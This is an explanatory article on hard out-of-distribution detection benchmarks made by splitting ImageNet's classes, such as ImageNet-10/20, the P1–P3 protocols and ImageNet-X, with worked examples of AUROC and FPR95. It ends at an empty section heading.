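# Hard out-of-distribution benchmarks made by splitting ImageNet's classes: ImageNet-10/20 and the ImageNet-protocol

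## Out-of-distribution detection and the standard ImageNet test

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the categories a machine-learning model was trained on. In image classification, a model learns a fixed list of classes from labelled photographs and then assigns every image to one of them. A classifier trained only on dogs, cats and horses will label a teapot as one of the three, possibly with high confidence. An OOD detector is an extra step that flags the teapot. Depending on the application, the system might then call in a person, move to a safe state or abstain, as Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein note in *In or Out?* (2023).

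Researchers usually test these detectors with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They treat 1,000 ImageNet classes as known and take the unknown images from other collections. Some harder tests instead split ImageNet's own classes into known and unknown ones. One such test uses two small sets of classes, ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, and another is the ImageNet-protocol of Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther.

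### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The classes on the classifier's list are the known, or in-distribution (ID), classes. All others are unknown, or out-of-distribution (OOD). Ming, Cai and colleagues point out in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) that the line between them depends on the task, not on what the model saw earlier in its training. If the task lists only dogs, cats and horses, a wolf is unknown even if the model was trained on millions of wolf images from the internet.

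A detector gives each image a score, and here a high score means the image looks like a known one. It accepts images that score at or above a threshold and rejects the rest, so it can err by rejecting a known image or by accepting an unknown one. Raising the threshold makes the first error more common and the second less common. Nobody can collect a fair sample of everything unknown in advance, so researchers commonly set the threshold from known images alone, at the level that 95% of them pass.

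*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test suite, formally defines "unknown" in terms of pairs of an image and its true label. A distribution of such pairs is OOD if, for every δ between 0 and 1 and every positive ε, however small, some region contains more than δ of that distribution's probability and less than ε of the known distribution's. The paper's example is a car when the known dataset contains only animals, since an image paired with the label "car" has zero probability in that dataset. Because the definition includes the label, a wolf that looks exactly like a husky is also OOD if huskies are a known class and wolves are not. Such cases are hard because the detector receives only the image.

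Open-set recognition is a closely related task that scores a model both on rejecting unknown images and on classifying the known ones accurately. In OOD detection, a known image counts as a success if the detector accepts it, even if the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog. The two research communities have used somewhat different test sets, and the practice of splitting one dataset into known and unknown parts comes largely from open-set recognition.

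### Semantic and covariate shift, near and far

A semantic shift is a change in class, such as from photographs of dogs to photographs of teapots. A covariate shift changes how images look but not their class, such as from sharp photographs of dogs to blurred ones. In the notation of *COOkeD* (2025), semantic shift changes the distribution of labels P(Y), to the point that new classes appear, while covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs P(X) through lighting, style or quality. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that covariate shift must leave the relation between input and label unchanged.

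An ideal detector flags images of new classes but not images of known classes that only look different. A blurred dog is still a dog, so the classifier should recognise it. Zhang and colleagues test this in what they call full-spectrum detection, which adds corrupted, restyled and resampled ImageNet images to the in-distribution test set. All the methods they tried performed considerably worse in this setting than in the usual one.

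Unknown classes also differ in how far they lie from the known ones. For a classifier that knows dogs, a wolf is near-OOD and a close-up of woven cloth is far-OOD. Researchers also use these terms in at least two other ways. *COOkeD* defines near-OOD sets as those with only a semantic shift, and far-OOD sets as those that add a marked covariate shift. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues group datasets by how badly existing detectors do on them, because it is not obvious how to rank a new class's distance from 1,000 varied ones. So when a paper reports that near-OOD detection on ImageNet is harder than far-OOD detection, the result partly follows from how the datasets were grouped.

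### AUROC and FPR95

Papers mostly report results using two numbers, which a small example can explain. Suppose a detector gives 20 known images these scores: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.30. It also scores ten unknown images, as follows.

| Score of the unknown image | Known images that score higher (of 20) | Accepted at a threshold of 0.55? |
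|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 10 | yes |
| 0.72 | 16 | yes |
| 0.60 | 18 | yes |
| 0.50 | 19 | no |
| 0.45 | 19 | no |
| 0.40 | 19 | no |
| 0.35 | 19 | no |
| 0.25 | 20 | no |
| 0.20 | 20 | no |
| 0.10 | 20 | no |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one. There are 20 × 10 = 200 pairs here. The middle column adds up to 180 correctly ordered pairs, so the AUROC is 180/200, or 90%. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. The curve plots the share of known images accepted against the share of unknown images accepted as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the same probability and doesn't depend on any single threshold.

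FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, and lower is better. The detector reaches 95% by accepting 19 of the 20 known images, which puts the threshold at 0.55. It also accepts three of the ten unknown images at that threshold, so FPR95 is 30%.

The same change can affect FPR95 and AUROC quite differently. If the known image at 0.55 had scored 0.38 instead, the threshold would drop to 0.38 and six unknown images would pass, doubling FPR95 to 60%. AUROC would fall only from 90% to 88.5%, since three of the 200 pairs would change order. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring known images, which is a reason to use both figures. FPR95 also has some sampling noise. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues show in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) that, for a fixed threshold and n unknown images, its standard error is at most 1/(2√n). That bound is about two percentage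 points for the 655 images in their test.

FPR95 figures from different papers are not always comparable, because papers differ on which images count as "positive". Rozumnyi et al. and Ming et al. treat the known images as positive, as does the example above. Zhang et al. treat the unknown images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of known images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unknown ones. AUROC is the same under either convention.

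### ImageNet, WordNet and the softmax baseline

ImageNet-1k, the version nearly everyone uses, has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Its classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and links each set to broader and narrower ones, so that a breed of dog sits under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". The images came from web searches for the words in each synonym set, and people checked that they fitted the set's definition. The 1,000 classes come from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, and several OOD test sets take their images from its remaining classes.

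The simplest detector needs nothing beyond the classifier itself. A neural network ends in one raw number, or logit, per class, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2017, is the largest probability a classifier assigns to any of its known classes. With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, it is 0.94, which suggests a known image. With logits of 2, 1.5 and 1, it is only 0.51, which suggests an unknown one. The method's weakness is that the probabilities must sum to one over the known classes, with no option for "none of these", and networks often assign nearly all of the probability to one class even when an image is unrelated to the task. Still, Bitterwolf and colleagues compared eleven detection methods over many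 networks and found that many did not consistently beat this baseline.

CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, allows another approach. It has one network for images and one for text, trained to produce similar outputs when a caption belongs to an image and dissimilar outputs when it does not. A user can then classify an image by writing captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and choosing the one whose output is closest to the image's. This is called "zero-shot" classification because it needs no training on the chosen classes. Like an ordinary classifier, CLIP will match a tree to "bird" if no class on the list is closer. Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), the detector that Ming and colleagues built on CLIP, applies a softmax to these similarities and uses the largest value as its score.

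### What the standard benchmark contains

For several years the usual ImageNet test paired the 1,000 known classes with subsets of four other datasets. The iNaturalist subset has 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species. SUN and Places are collections of scenes, and the Places subset covers 50 kinds of environment. Textures has 5,640 images of 47 patterns, such as stripes. The categories chosen for these subsets were supposed to be absent from ImageNet-1k, but later checks found objects from the known classes in many of the images.

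Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *TINS* that the softmax baseline averages an AUROC of 81.63% and an FPR95 of 69.61% on these four sets. Their CLIP-based method, also called TINS, reaches 98.51% and 6.72%. On iNaturalist it accepts about one unknown image in 500. That leaves very little room to tell good methods apart.

OpenOOD v1.5 keeps iNaturalist and Textures, drops SUN and Places, and adds three sets. It uses 45,000 of ImageNet's validation images as the known test images and the other 5,000 for tuning. Its far-OOD group consists of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. OpenImage-O contains everyday photographs that human labellers judged to lie outside ImageNet-1k.

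Its near-OOD group consists of two datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard, from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, contains 49,000 images in 980 ImageNet-21K categories, chosen by their distance from the known classes in the WordNet tree. For NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), Bitterwolf and colleagues picked 64 classes and looked at every image themselves, discarding any in which a known object was even partly visible, which left 5,879 images. Of these classes, 35 come from a dataset of wildlife and plant species, seven from a dataset of food, and only one from ImageNet-21K. The rest come from other small sources, including photographs newly collected from the web.

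The table gives AUROC on each set for the softmax baseline, as reported in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), and for TINS. The two methods use different networks, so the gaps between the columns reflect the networks as well as the detection scores.

| Set | Group | Unknown images | Softmax baseline | TINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 980 ImageNet-21K categories | 72.09% | 81.38% |
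| NINCO | near | 64 hand-checked classes | 79.95% | 83.91% |
| iNaturalist | far | 110 plant species | 88.41% | 99.93% |
| Textures | far | 47 patterns | 82.43% | 97.83% |
| OpenImage-O | far | everyday photographs | 84.86% | 92.99% |

The gap between the near-OOD and far-OOD groups is small for the baseline, with only two and a half points between NINCO and Textures, but wide for TINS. TINS averages an AUROC of 82.65% on near-OOD and 96.92% on far-OOD. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, it also accepts 57.88% of near-OOD images and 12.99% of far-OOD images (FPR95). Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, report similar AUROCs for another CLIP-based method, 82.20% and 96.71%.

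Near-OOD detection has improved slowly. The best near-OOD result that Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 was 82.16%, from an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier with extra data augmentation and a method that edits the network's internal activations. TINS is half a point better. In the 2024 experiments, replacing the softmax baseline with the activation method, without the extra augmentation, raised far-OOD AUROC by more than ten points but near-OOD AUROC by only about two. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD sets, which seems likely.

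A stronger network can do better, though. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large vision model, and took the best result for each dataset. FPR95 fell to 16.9% on NINCO and 33.1% on SSB-hard, with AUROCs of 96.7% and 92.7%. Choosing the best detector separately for each dataset makes the results look better, and EVA02-L had trained on labels from ImageNet-21K, the collection that SSB-hard is drawn from. Still, the results suggest that good detection on the near-OOD sets is possible, and that 82% reflects the performance of mid-sized networks rather than a limit of the task.

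### Recognising the dataset instead of the class

Taking unknown images from outside ImageNet creates a more basic problem. A texture close-up differs from an ImageNet photograph in what it shows, but also in framing, distance and how it was collected. If a detector rejects the image, we cannot tell from the score which of these differences caused the rejection. Much of the success on far-OOD sets might come from covariate shift, which a good detector should ignore. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that even the carefully curated NINCO brings in images from outside ImageNet's own pipeline, and that a detector could exploit the resulting shift.

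Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much a detector can gain by learning to recognise a particular dataset. They took 11 networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a simple linear rule to their internal features to separate known images from unknown ones. In the usual procedure, the rule is fitted on half the images of an OOD dataset and tested on the other half, which gave an AUROC of 98.91%. When they instead fitted the rule on the other OOD datasets and tested it on the one left out, the AUROC dropped to 91.65%. A score that used no unknown images got 89.13%. About three quarters of the apparent gain from fitting therefore came from recognising the dataset.

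Besides camera and style, a good part of what distinguishes a dataset is its content. In a second experiment, Lee and Kang gave the rule each image's distance to every known class, once in a fixed class order and once sorted by size, which hides which class each distance belongs to. The distances were the same in both versions, but the gap between the two procedures was 8.33 points with the fixed order and 3.11 with the sorted distances. Images in a set made up entirely of plants will tend to be close to the same few known classes, and a rule can learn that.

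The experiment also concerns detectors that learn from unknown images, which the softmax baseline does not do. Lee and Kang found almost no inflation when a method followed the common practice of tuning just one constant on a separate validation dataset. Their result shows that the features carry enough information to identify a dataset, but not that ordinary detectors rely on that information.

Results are more doubtful for methods that adapt during the test. TINS learns new descriptions of the unknown from test images it flags as likely out-of-distribution. When Yang and colleagues tested it on the four older datasets one after another without a reset, its average FPR95 rose from 6.72% to 9.60%. That is still a strong result, but some of the original advantage seems to have come from testing on one kind of unknown at a time.

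Rozumnyi and colleagues searched ImageNet's validation set for mislabelled images whose real subject is not among the 1,000 classes, and found 655. With the same EVA02-L network and the best of the 21 detectors, FPR95 on these images was 65.0%, nearly four times the figure for NINCO. Part of the difference may be because these images come from the same source as ImageNet's other images. But the people who checked ImageNet's labels had also mistaken each one for a known class, so the images are unusually close to known classes, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

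The direct remedy is to take the known and unknown images from one dataset. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, describes the simplest version, which is to leave one or more classes out of training and use them as the unknown images. All the photographs then come from the same search engines, period and labelling procedure, so recognising the source no longer helps. The experimenter can also choose how similar the known and unknown classes are, for example by using dogs as known and wolves as unknown.

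Zhang and colleagues accept that such splits suit the study of near-OOD detection because they minimize covariate shift, but they object to the scale. Earlier work in open-set recognition often trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, and tested on the other four, which is far from realistic deployment conditions. Zhang and colleagues prefer to keep all 1,000 ImageNet classes as known and use SSB-hard for unknown images from the same source. An ImageNet split can be much larger than six classes against four, but moving classes to the unknown side still leaves fewer known classes.

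## How ImageNet's classes are divided into known and unknown sets

Splitting ImageNet means that known and unknown images come from the same source. The choice of unknown classes then largely determines how hard the test is. Telling beagles from bassets, for example, is much harder than telling dogs from vehicles. Researchers have divided the classes at random, by hand, by position in the WordNet tree and, in one case, by taking the first 100 classes on the list.

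### Earlier splits

Researchers in open-set recognition split the classes of both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and often chose the known classes at random. In *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) identified only a few papers that used ImageNet. Some divided its classes at random. Others used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k as known and took unknown classes from the rest of ImageNet, as SSB-hard does.

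Palechor and colleagues objected that research groups kept inventing their own splits, which made results very hard to compare. Nobody had specified how similar the known and unknown classes were either, so readers couldn't judge in which situations a method would work. For example, ImageNet-1k has 118 dog breeds, so randomly splitting its classes in half would leave about 59 breeds known and 59 unknown, alongside other unknown classes with no close relative among the known ones. The score would average over all the unknown classes, and another random split would give a different mixture.

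Palechor and colleagues made another complaint, that the large-scale ImageNet protocol by Vaze and colleagues separated unknown classes by visual rather than semantic similarity, though they added in a footnote that its criteria were unspecified. This complaint seems less fair, because that protocol is the origin of SSB-hard, whose classes were selected by WordNet distance according to Zhang and colleagues.

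### ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20

Ming and colleagues built two small sets to test MCM, their CLIP-based detector. ImageNet-10 copies the ten categories of CIFAR-10 but uses full-size ImageNet photographs instead of 32-by-32-pixel images. For ImageNet-20, they picked 20 classes similar to those ten. Each set serves as the unknown set when the other is known, which gives two tests.

Ming and colleagues give only one example of a close pair, dog and wolf. The other matches in the table are inferred from the classes themselves.

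| CIFAR-10 category | ImageNet-10 class | Closest classes in ImageNet-20 |
|---|---|---|
| airplane | warplane | space shuttle, balloon, missile |
| automobile | sports car | moped, snowmobile |
| bird | brambling (a finch) | no birds |
| cat | Siamese cat | no cats; Arctic fox, timber wolf and brown bear are also carnivores |
| deer | antelope | zebra |
| dog | Swiss mountain dog | timber wolf, Arctic fox |
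| frog | bullfrog | common newt, spotted salamander |
| horse | horse | zebra |
| ship | container ship | sailboat, canoe |
| truck | garbage truck | tank, steam locomotive |

ImageNet-1k has no deer class, so an antelope class is used instead. The remaining ImageNet-20 classes are bullet train, starfish, frilled lizard, green lizard and African crocodile. ImageNet-10 has no invertebrate to pair with the starfish and no reptile to pair with the lizards and the crocodile. ImageNet-20 likewise has no bird to pair with the brambling, which is a known class. "Semantically similar" therefore describes some of the pairs well and others hardly at all.

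Ming and colleagues say they chose the 20 classes by distance in WordNet, but they give no formula or cut-off. The simplest such distance counts the links between two classes through their nearest common ancestor. The path from timber wolf to Swiss mountain dog has six links, going up through wolf to canine, then down through dog, working dog and Sennenhund (a group of Swiss breeds). The path from timber wolf to Siamese cat has seven, going up one step further to carnivore, then down through feline, cat and domestic cat. By this count the wolf is almost as close to the cat as to the dog, partly because WordNet divides dogs so finely. Link counts are only a rough guide to how alike two animals look.

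Missile is another class whose WordNet grouping doesn't match its appearance. A missile in flight can look much like a warplane, but in the groupings that Palechor and colleagues used, missile falls under "device", with accordions and parking meters. Balloon falls under "aircraft", though it looks much less like a warplane than a missile does.

ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so ImageNet-10 has only 500 test images and ImageNet-20 has 1,000. When ImageNet-10 is the known set, the FPR95 threshold depends on its 25 lowest-scoring images. An FPR95 of 10% measured with ImageNet-10 as the unknown set has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, even if the threshold is treated as fixed, so a one-point difference between two methods means little.

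*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) alternates ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 as the known and unknown sets, and describes this as a more challenging task because their labels are similar.

### A mismatch in the printed list of ImageNet-20

Every ImageNet class has a WordNet identifier, an "n" followed by eight digits. In the appendix where Ming and colleagues list their classes, two identifiers don't match the names beside them.

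| Identifier | Name in the appendix | Class it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| n01631663 | zebra | eft |
| n02391049 | frilled lizard | zebra |

The class names and identifiers in the ImageNet-20 list differ on one of the 20 classes. The names include zebra and frilled lizard, while the identifiers include those for zebra and eft, the young land-living stage of a newt. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, lists n01631663 as eft. The class lists of Palechor and colleagues give n02391049 as zebra and n01688243 as frilled lizard, but n01688243 does not appear in the ImageNet-20 list. An editing mistake seems the most likely cause.

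Ming and colleagues released a script for generating the sets. ImageNet's image folders are named by identifier, so if the script repeats the printed identifiers, it would collect images of efts and zebras. Anyone rebuilding the set should check the script's identifiers before comparing scores.

The effect on detection is probably small. When ImageNet-20 is the unknown set, CLIP is not given its class names, so the only change is that one amphibian replaces one lizard, which would make the set slightly closer to the bullfrog. When ImageNet-20 is the known set, the names matter because CLIP compares each image with them. If the script paired the printed names with the printed identifiers, zebra photographs would be labelled "frilled lizard" and eft photographs "zebra". But MCM takes the best match over the whole list, so a zebra photograph would still score high on "zebra", and an eft would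 probably score high on "common newt". The detector would accept both, but CLIP's answers for these two classes would count as wrong, lowering its measured classification accuracy.

Some other names in the appendix are correct but broader than the official ones. Its "sailboat" is schooner in ImageNet's *browse synsets* list, and its "antelope" and "horse" are impala and sorrel (a reddish-brown horse) in the lists of Palechor and colleagues. The choice of name is part of the method for a CLIP-based detector, because a prompt with the word "horse" may match the photographs better or worse than one with "sorrel".

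Ming and colleagues also made ImageNet-100, a random draw of 100 ImageNet-1k classes with a published class list. Despite its name, it isn't a class-split benchmark, because it has no matching unknown set. Ming and colleagues paired it with iNaturalist and the other outside datasets, and Liang and colleagues paired an ImageNet-100 with NINCO and similar collections.

### ImageNet-protocol: P1, P2 and P3

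Palechor and colleagues wanted splits with known levels of difficulty, so they made three protocols, P1, P2 and P3. These add a third group, called negative classes, which lie outside the known set but whose images may appear in training so that a network can learn to reject them. The network can learn to assign these images to an extra output for "none of these", or to spread its probability evenly over the known classes. Testing on negative and unknown classes separately shows whether the network rejects only the classes it was trained to reject.

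Palechor and colleagues built the protocols with robustness, a Python library that arranges the 1,000 classes as the leaves of a WordNet tree. The library's guide, *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet*, defines a superclass as a broad class that contains several of the original ones, such as "dog" or "furniture". Palechor and colleagues picked superclasses and assigned the classes under them to the three roles. The table gives the number of classes and images for each.

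| Protocol and role | Classes | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 known: dogs | 116 | 116,218 | 29,055 | 5,800 |
| P1 negative: other four-legged animals | 67 | 69,680 | 17,420 | 3,350 |
| P1 unknown: non-animals | 166 | none | none | 8,300 |
| P2 known: half of the hunting dogs | 30 | 28,895 | 7,224 | 1,500 |
| P2 negative: the other half | 31 | 31,794 | 7,949 | 1,550 |
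| P2 unknown: other four-legged animals | 55 | none | none | 2,750 |
| P3 known: mixed animals, plants and objects | 151 | 154,522 | 38,633 | 7,550 |
| P3 negative: mixed | 97 | 98,202 | 24,549 | 4,850 |
| P3 unknown: mixed | 164 | none | none | 8,200 |

The protocols randomly split ImageNet-1k's original training images into 80% for training and 20% for validation. The test images are the original validation images, 50 per class. Unknown classes appear only in the test set, so tuning a method on the validation data reveals nothing about them. P1 uses 349 of ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes, P2 uses 116 and P3 uses 412.

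In **P1**, the unknown classes should be easy to reject and the known classes hard to classify. The known classes are dog breeds, the largest finely divided group in ImageNet, so the network has to tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier. Two of ImageNet-1k's breeds, Italian greyhound and whippet, appear in none of the protocols, although Palechor and colleagues call the known set "all dog classes". The unknown classes are 121 devices, 24 foods and 21 motor vehicles. They have little in common with the known classes, except that one of the devices is muzzle, whose photographs are likely to show dogs wearing one.

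Palechor and colleagues chose P1's negative classes to lie between the known and unknown classes. They cite earlier work which found that negative examples too far from the known classes don't help a network learn to reject. P1 therefore uses wolves, foxes, cats, bears, hoofed animals and similar groups as negatives, along with 20 primates, which the paper's summary includes among four-legged animals.

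**P2** is meant to make rejecting unknown classes moderately difficult. Palechor and colleagues describe its known and unknown classes as fairly distant in meaning but sharing visual features such as fur. They kept it small so that researchers can try many settings on it and use the best ones on P1 and P3.

The list of hunting dogs, ordered by identifier, is split in two to give the known and negative classes. The split falls among the terriers, so the Sealyham terrier is known and the Airedale is negative. The unknown classes are 47 wild and farm animals, all of which are negative classes in P1, and eight toy dogs, including the Chihuahua, the Pekinese and the toy terrier. Readers might not expect dogs among the unknown classes from the summary description, "other 4-legged animal classes". About one unknown image in seven shows a dog, and a detector that has learned to recognize dogs in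 general, rather than the 30 known breeds, will accept it as known.

**P3** is meant to be the hardest for rejection and easier for classification. It starts from 13 superclasses: dog, bird, insect, furniture, fish, monkey, car, feline, truck, fruit, fungus, boat and computer. Palechor and colleagues distributed the classes of each superclass over all three roles. The lists follow a regular pattern that the paper doesn't spell out. In order of identifier, every second class is known, and the ones in between go to negative, unknown and negative in turn. Among the birds, the first six run:

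- cock: known
- hen: negative
- ostrich: known
- brambling: unknown
- goldfinch: known
- house finch: negative

A detector for P3 must therefore accept goldfinches and reject bramblings, which are also finches. Some pairs are even more alike, such as the known class laptop and the unknown class notebook, which here means a notebook computer. A person probably could not tell those two apart in photographs.

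Palechor and colleagues say that P3's known and unknown classes come from the same ancestors, and they consider it very unlikely that OOD detectors could tell them apart. The class lists only partly support this. Of the 164 unknown classes, 48 come from the 13 shared superclasses. The other 116 come from superclasses with no known members: 48 kinds of clothing, 36 reptiles, 17 hoofed animals, 12 vegetables and three aircraft. A few of these still have close relatives among the known classes. Mushroom counts as a vegetable here, for example, while several fungi are known classes. But others, such as bikini and sombrero, are far from any known class.

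This matters for reading a P3 score. Every class has 50 test images, so the AUROC for the whole unknown set is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by their numbers of classes. Suppose a detector reaches 98% on the 116 classes from outside the shared superclasses and only 70% on the 48 from inside. Its P3 score would be

(116 × 98% + 48 × 70%) / 164 = 89.8%.

That looks respectable, but the detector does poorly on the classes that P3 was supposed to test. Reporting the 48 classes separately would solve the problem without extra work, since the lists are public.

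Palechor and colleagues could define similarity only through WordNet, and they write that it is unclear whether the negative classes also resemble the known ones in structure.

### Reuse as "hard" splits, and Split-4

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced NegPrompt, a CLIP-based detector that learns text prompts meaning roughly "not a dog" or "not a cat" and rejects images that match them. They tested it on P1, P2 and P3, which they renamed Split-1, Split-2 and Split-3 and described as hard OOD detection.

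The class counts are the same as in the original protocols, but there are no negative classes. NegPrompt learns its "negative prompts" from images of known classes only, so they are unrelated to the original protocols' negative classes. The training sets are also much smaller. Li and colleagues used 16 images per known class, or 1,856 images for Split-1, compared with Palechor and colleagues' 116,218.

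"Hard" is a misleading label for Split-1. Palechor and colleagues designed P1 as the easy protocol for rejecting unknowns, since its known classes are dogs and its unknown classes are objects and food. The hard part is telling the dog breeds apart, which AUROC and FPR95 don't measure.

Li and colleagues added Split-4 to cover all of ImageNet-1k. It treats the first 100 classes as known and the remaining 900 as unknown, with 5,000 known and 45,000 unknown test images. In the usual order by identifier, the first 100 classes run from tench, a fish, to goose. They are all animals, mostly birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish. The next class, black swan, is the first unknown one.

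A few of Split-4's unknown classes are therefore very close to known ones. The unknown classes also include other birds, such as flamingo and pelican, and other fish. But only 298 of the 900 unknown classes are animals, and many of those are mammals. The other two thirds include objects, buildings and food. Classes were divided by their order in the list, so Split-4 wasn't designed to have a particular level of closeness. Li and colleagues report an average over the four splits, which gives half its weight to Split-1 and Split-4 together, where most unknown images are far from the known classes.

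Li and colleagues noticed that scores on these four splits were generally better than on the standard benchmark. They attributed this to the number of known classes, which is much smaller than 1,000 in every split. This is plausible, since an unknown image then has fewer known classes to resemble. The distance between the known and unknown classes in Split-1 and Split-4 probably also helps.

### ImageNet-X

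In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 have too few classes, and that the known and unknown classes in ImageNet-protocol differ considerably in meaning. They also argue that scores on all of these splits have become too high to tell methods apart. The criticism of ImageNet-protocol clearly fits P1, but it fits P3 less well because 48 of P3's unknown classes share a superclass with known ones.

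Noda and colleagues' own split, ImageNet-X, divides all 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes at the lowest level of the WordNet tree. They group classes that share a parent, the WordNet entry directly above them, which gives 558 groups. They split each group into a known half and an unknown half, then balance the totals so that each side has 500 classes and 25,000 test images. In their example, the dalmatian is known and the Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, is unknown.

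For example, the group under "wolf" has four classes: timber wolf, white wolf, red wolf and coyote. Two become known and two unknown. Noda and colleagues don't describe how they choose them, but timber wolf and red wolf could be known while white wolf and coyote are unknown. The detector would then have to accept timber wolves and reject white wolves. In P1 all four classes are negative, and in P2 all four are unknown, so neither protocol requires such a fine distinction.

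The "wild dog" group has three classes (dingo, dhole and African hunting dog), so one side gets two and the other gets one. The balancing step evens out these differences across groups.

A group with only one class can't be halved. If all 558 groups had at least two classes, ImageNet-1k would need at least 1,116 classes. It has 1,000, so at least 116 groups contain only one. The true number must be higher, because some groups, such as "wolf", contain more than two. Zebra is the only ImageNet-1k class directly under "equine", and sorrel is the only one under "horse", so the rule doesn't guarantee that they fall on opposite sides, even though they are an obvious pair to test. ImageNet-X therefore guarantees a close relative on the other side of the split for most classes at best.

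Halving each group improves most on a random split into 500 and 500 when the groups are small. It always separates a group of two, while a random split does so only half the time. In a group of four, a random split already leaves any given class with at least one sibling on the other side about 88% of the time. Large groups such as the terriers would be divided either way. Halving also makes the result depend less on chance.

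Noda and colleagues' companion test, ImageNet-FS-X, uses the same class lists with altered versions of ImageNet, so both the known and the unknown images have covariate shift.

### The designs compared

| Design | Known classes | Unknown classes | How the classes were chosen | Closeness of unknown to known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 against ImageNet-20 | 10 (or 20) | 20 (or 10) | CIFAR-10's categories; then WordNet distance, with no stated cut-off | mixed: wolf is close to dog, starfish to nothing |
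| P1, or Split-1 | 116 | 166 | dogs against devices, food and motor vehicles | far |
| P2, or Split-2 | 30 | 55 | half of the hunting dogs against other four-legged animals | medium, with eight toy dogs close |
| P3, or Split-3 | 151 | 164 | 13 shared superclasses, plus five that are only unknown | close for 48 classes, mostly farther for 116 |
| Split-4 | 100 | 900 | order of the class list | mostly far, with some close birds and fish |
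| ImageNet-X | 500 | 500 | halving of groups with the same WordNet parent | close for most classes; no guarantee for groups of one |

Besides closeness, these designs differ in how many known classes they have and how hard those classes are to tell apart. The number of known classes ranges from 10 to 500, and within ImageNet-protocol it is 116 in P1, 30 in P2 and 151 in P3. The known classes are all dogs in P1 and P2, but a broad mixture in P3. If a detector does worse on P3 than on P1, closer unknown classes are one possible reason, but the larger and more varied set of known classes could also contribute. Isolating the effect of closeness would require keeping the known classes fixed and changing only the unknown ones.

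## Why an unknown class close to a known one is harder to detect

A detector gives each image one score, so it can separate known from unknown images only as far as their scores differ. Images from a class close to a known one tend to get nearly the same scores as known images. Sometimes this is because the two classes look alike. In other cases a person can easily see the difference, but either the network never learned it or the score doesn't reflect what the network learned.

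### Overlapping scores

Suppose a detector's scores for known images form a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. Accepting 95% of them puts the threshold at 70 − 1.645 × 10, or about 53.6. Suppose also that the scores of an unknown class form a bell curve of the same width around a lower mean. If d is the gap between the two means, counted in standard deviations, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and FPR95 = Φ(1.645 − d),

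where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Mean score of the unknown class | Gap d | Area the two curves share | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 4.6% | 99.8% | 0.9% |
| 40 | 3 | 13.4% | 98.3% | 8.8% |
| 50 | 2 | 31.7% | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| 60 | 1 | 61.7% | 76.0% | 74.0% |
| 70 | 0 | 100% | 50.0% | 95.0% |

If close-ups of cloth average 40 and wolves average 60, the detector accepts about 9% of the cloth images and 74% of the wolves. No threshold separates the wolves well from the known images, because the share of known images rejected plus the share of unknown images accepted is always at least the area where the two curves overlap, which is 62% for the wolves. This sum is lowest at a threshold of 65, halfway between the means, where the detector rejects 31% of the known images and accepts 31% of the wolves.

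A better score could separate the curves, but only if the images themselves differ. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) defines known and unknown distributions as overlapping if both have positive density on the same non-negligible region of possible images. Error-free detection is then impossible, as *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) points out. The known class laptop and the unknown class notebook in P3 probably overlap in this way.

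*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* also covers the case where known and unknown images do not overlap. Even then, under certain conditions on the detectors a learning algorithm can choose from, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal performance for every possible unknown distribution. This is unsurprising because training uses only known images. These results concern the worst case over whole families of unknown distributions, so they do not show that wolves in particular are undetectable when dogs are known.

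### The MCM score for a dog, a wolf and a texture

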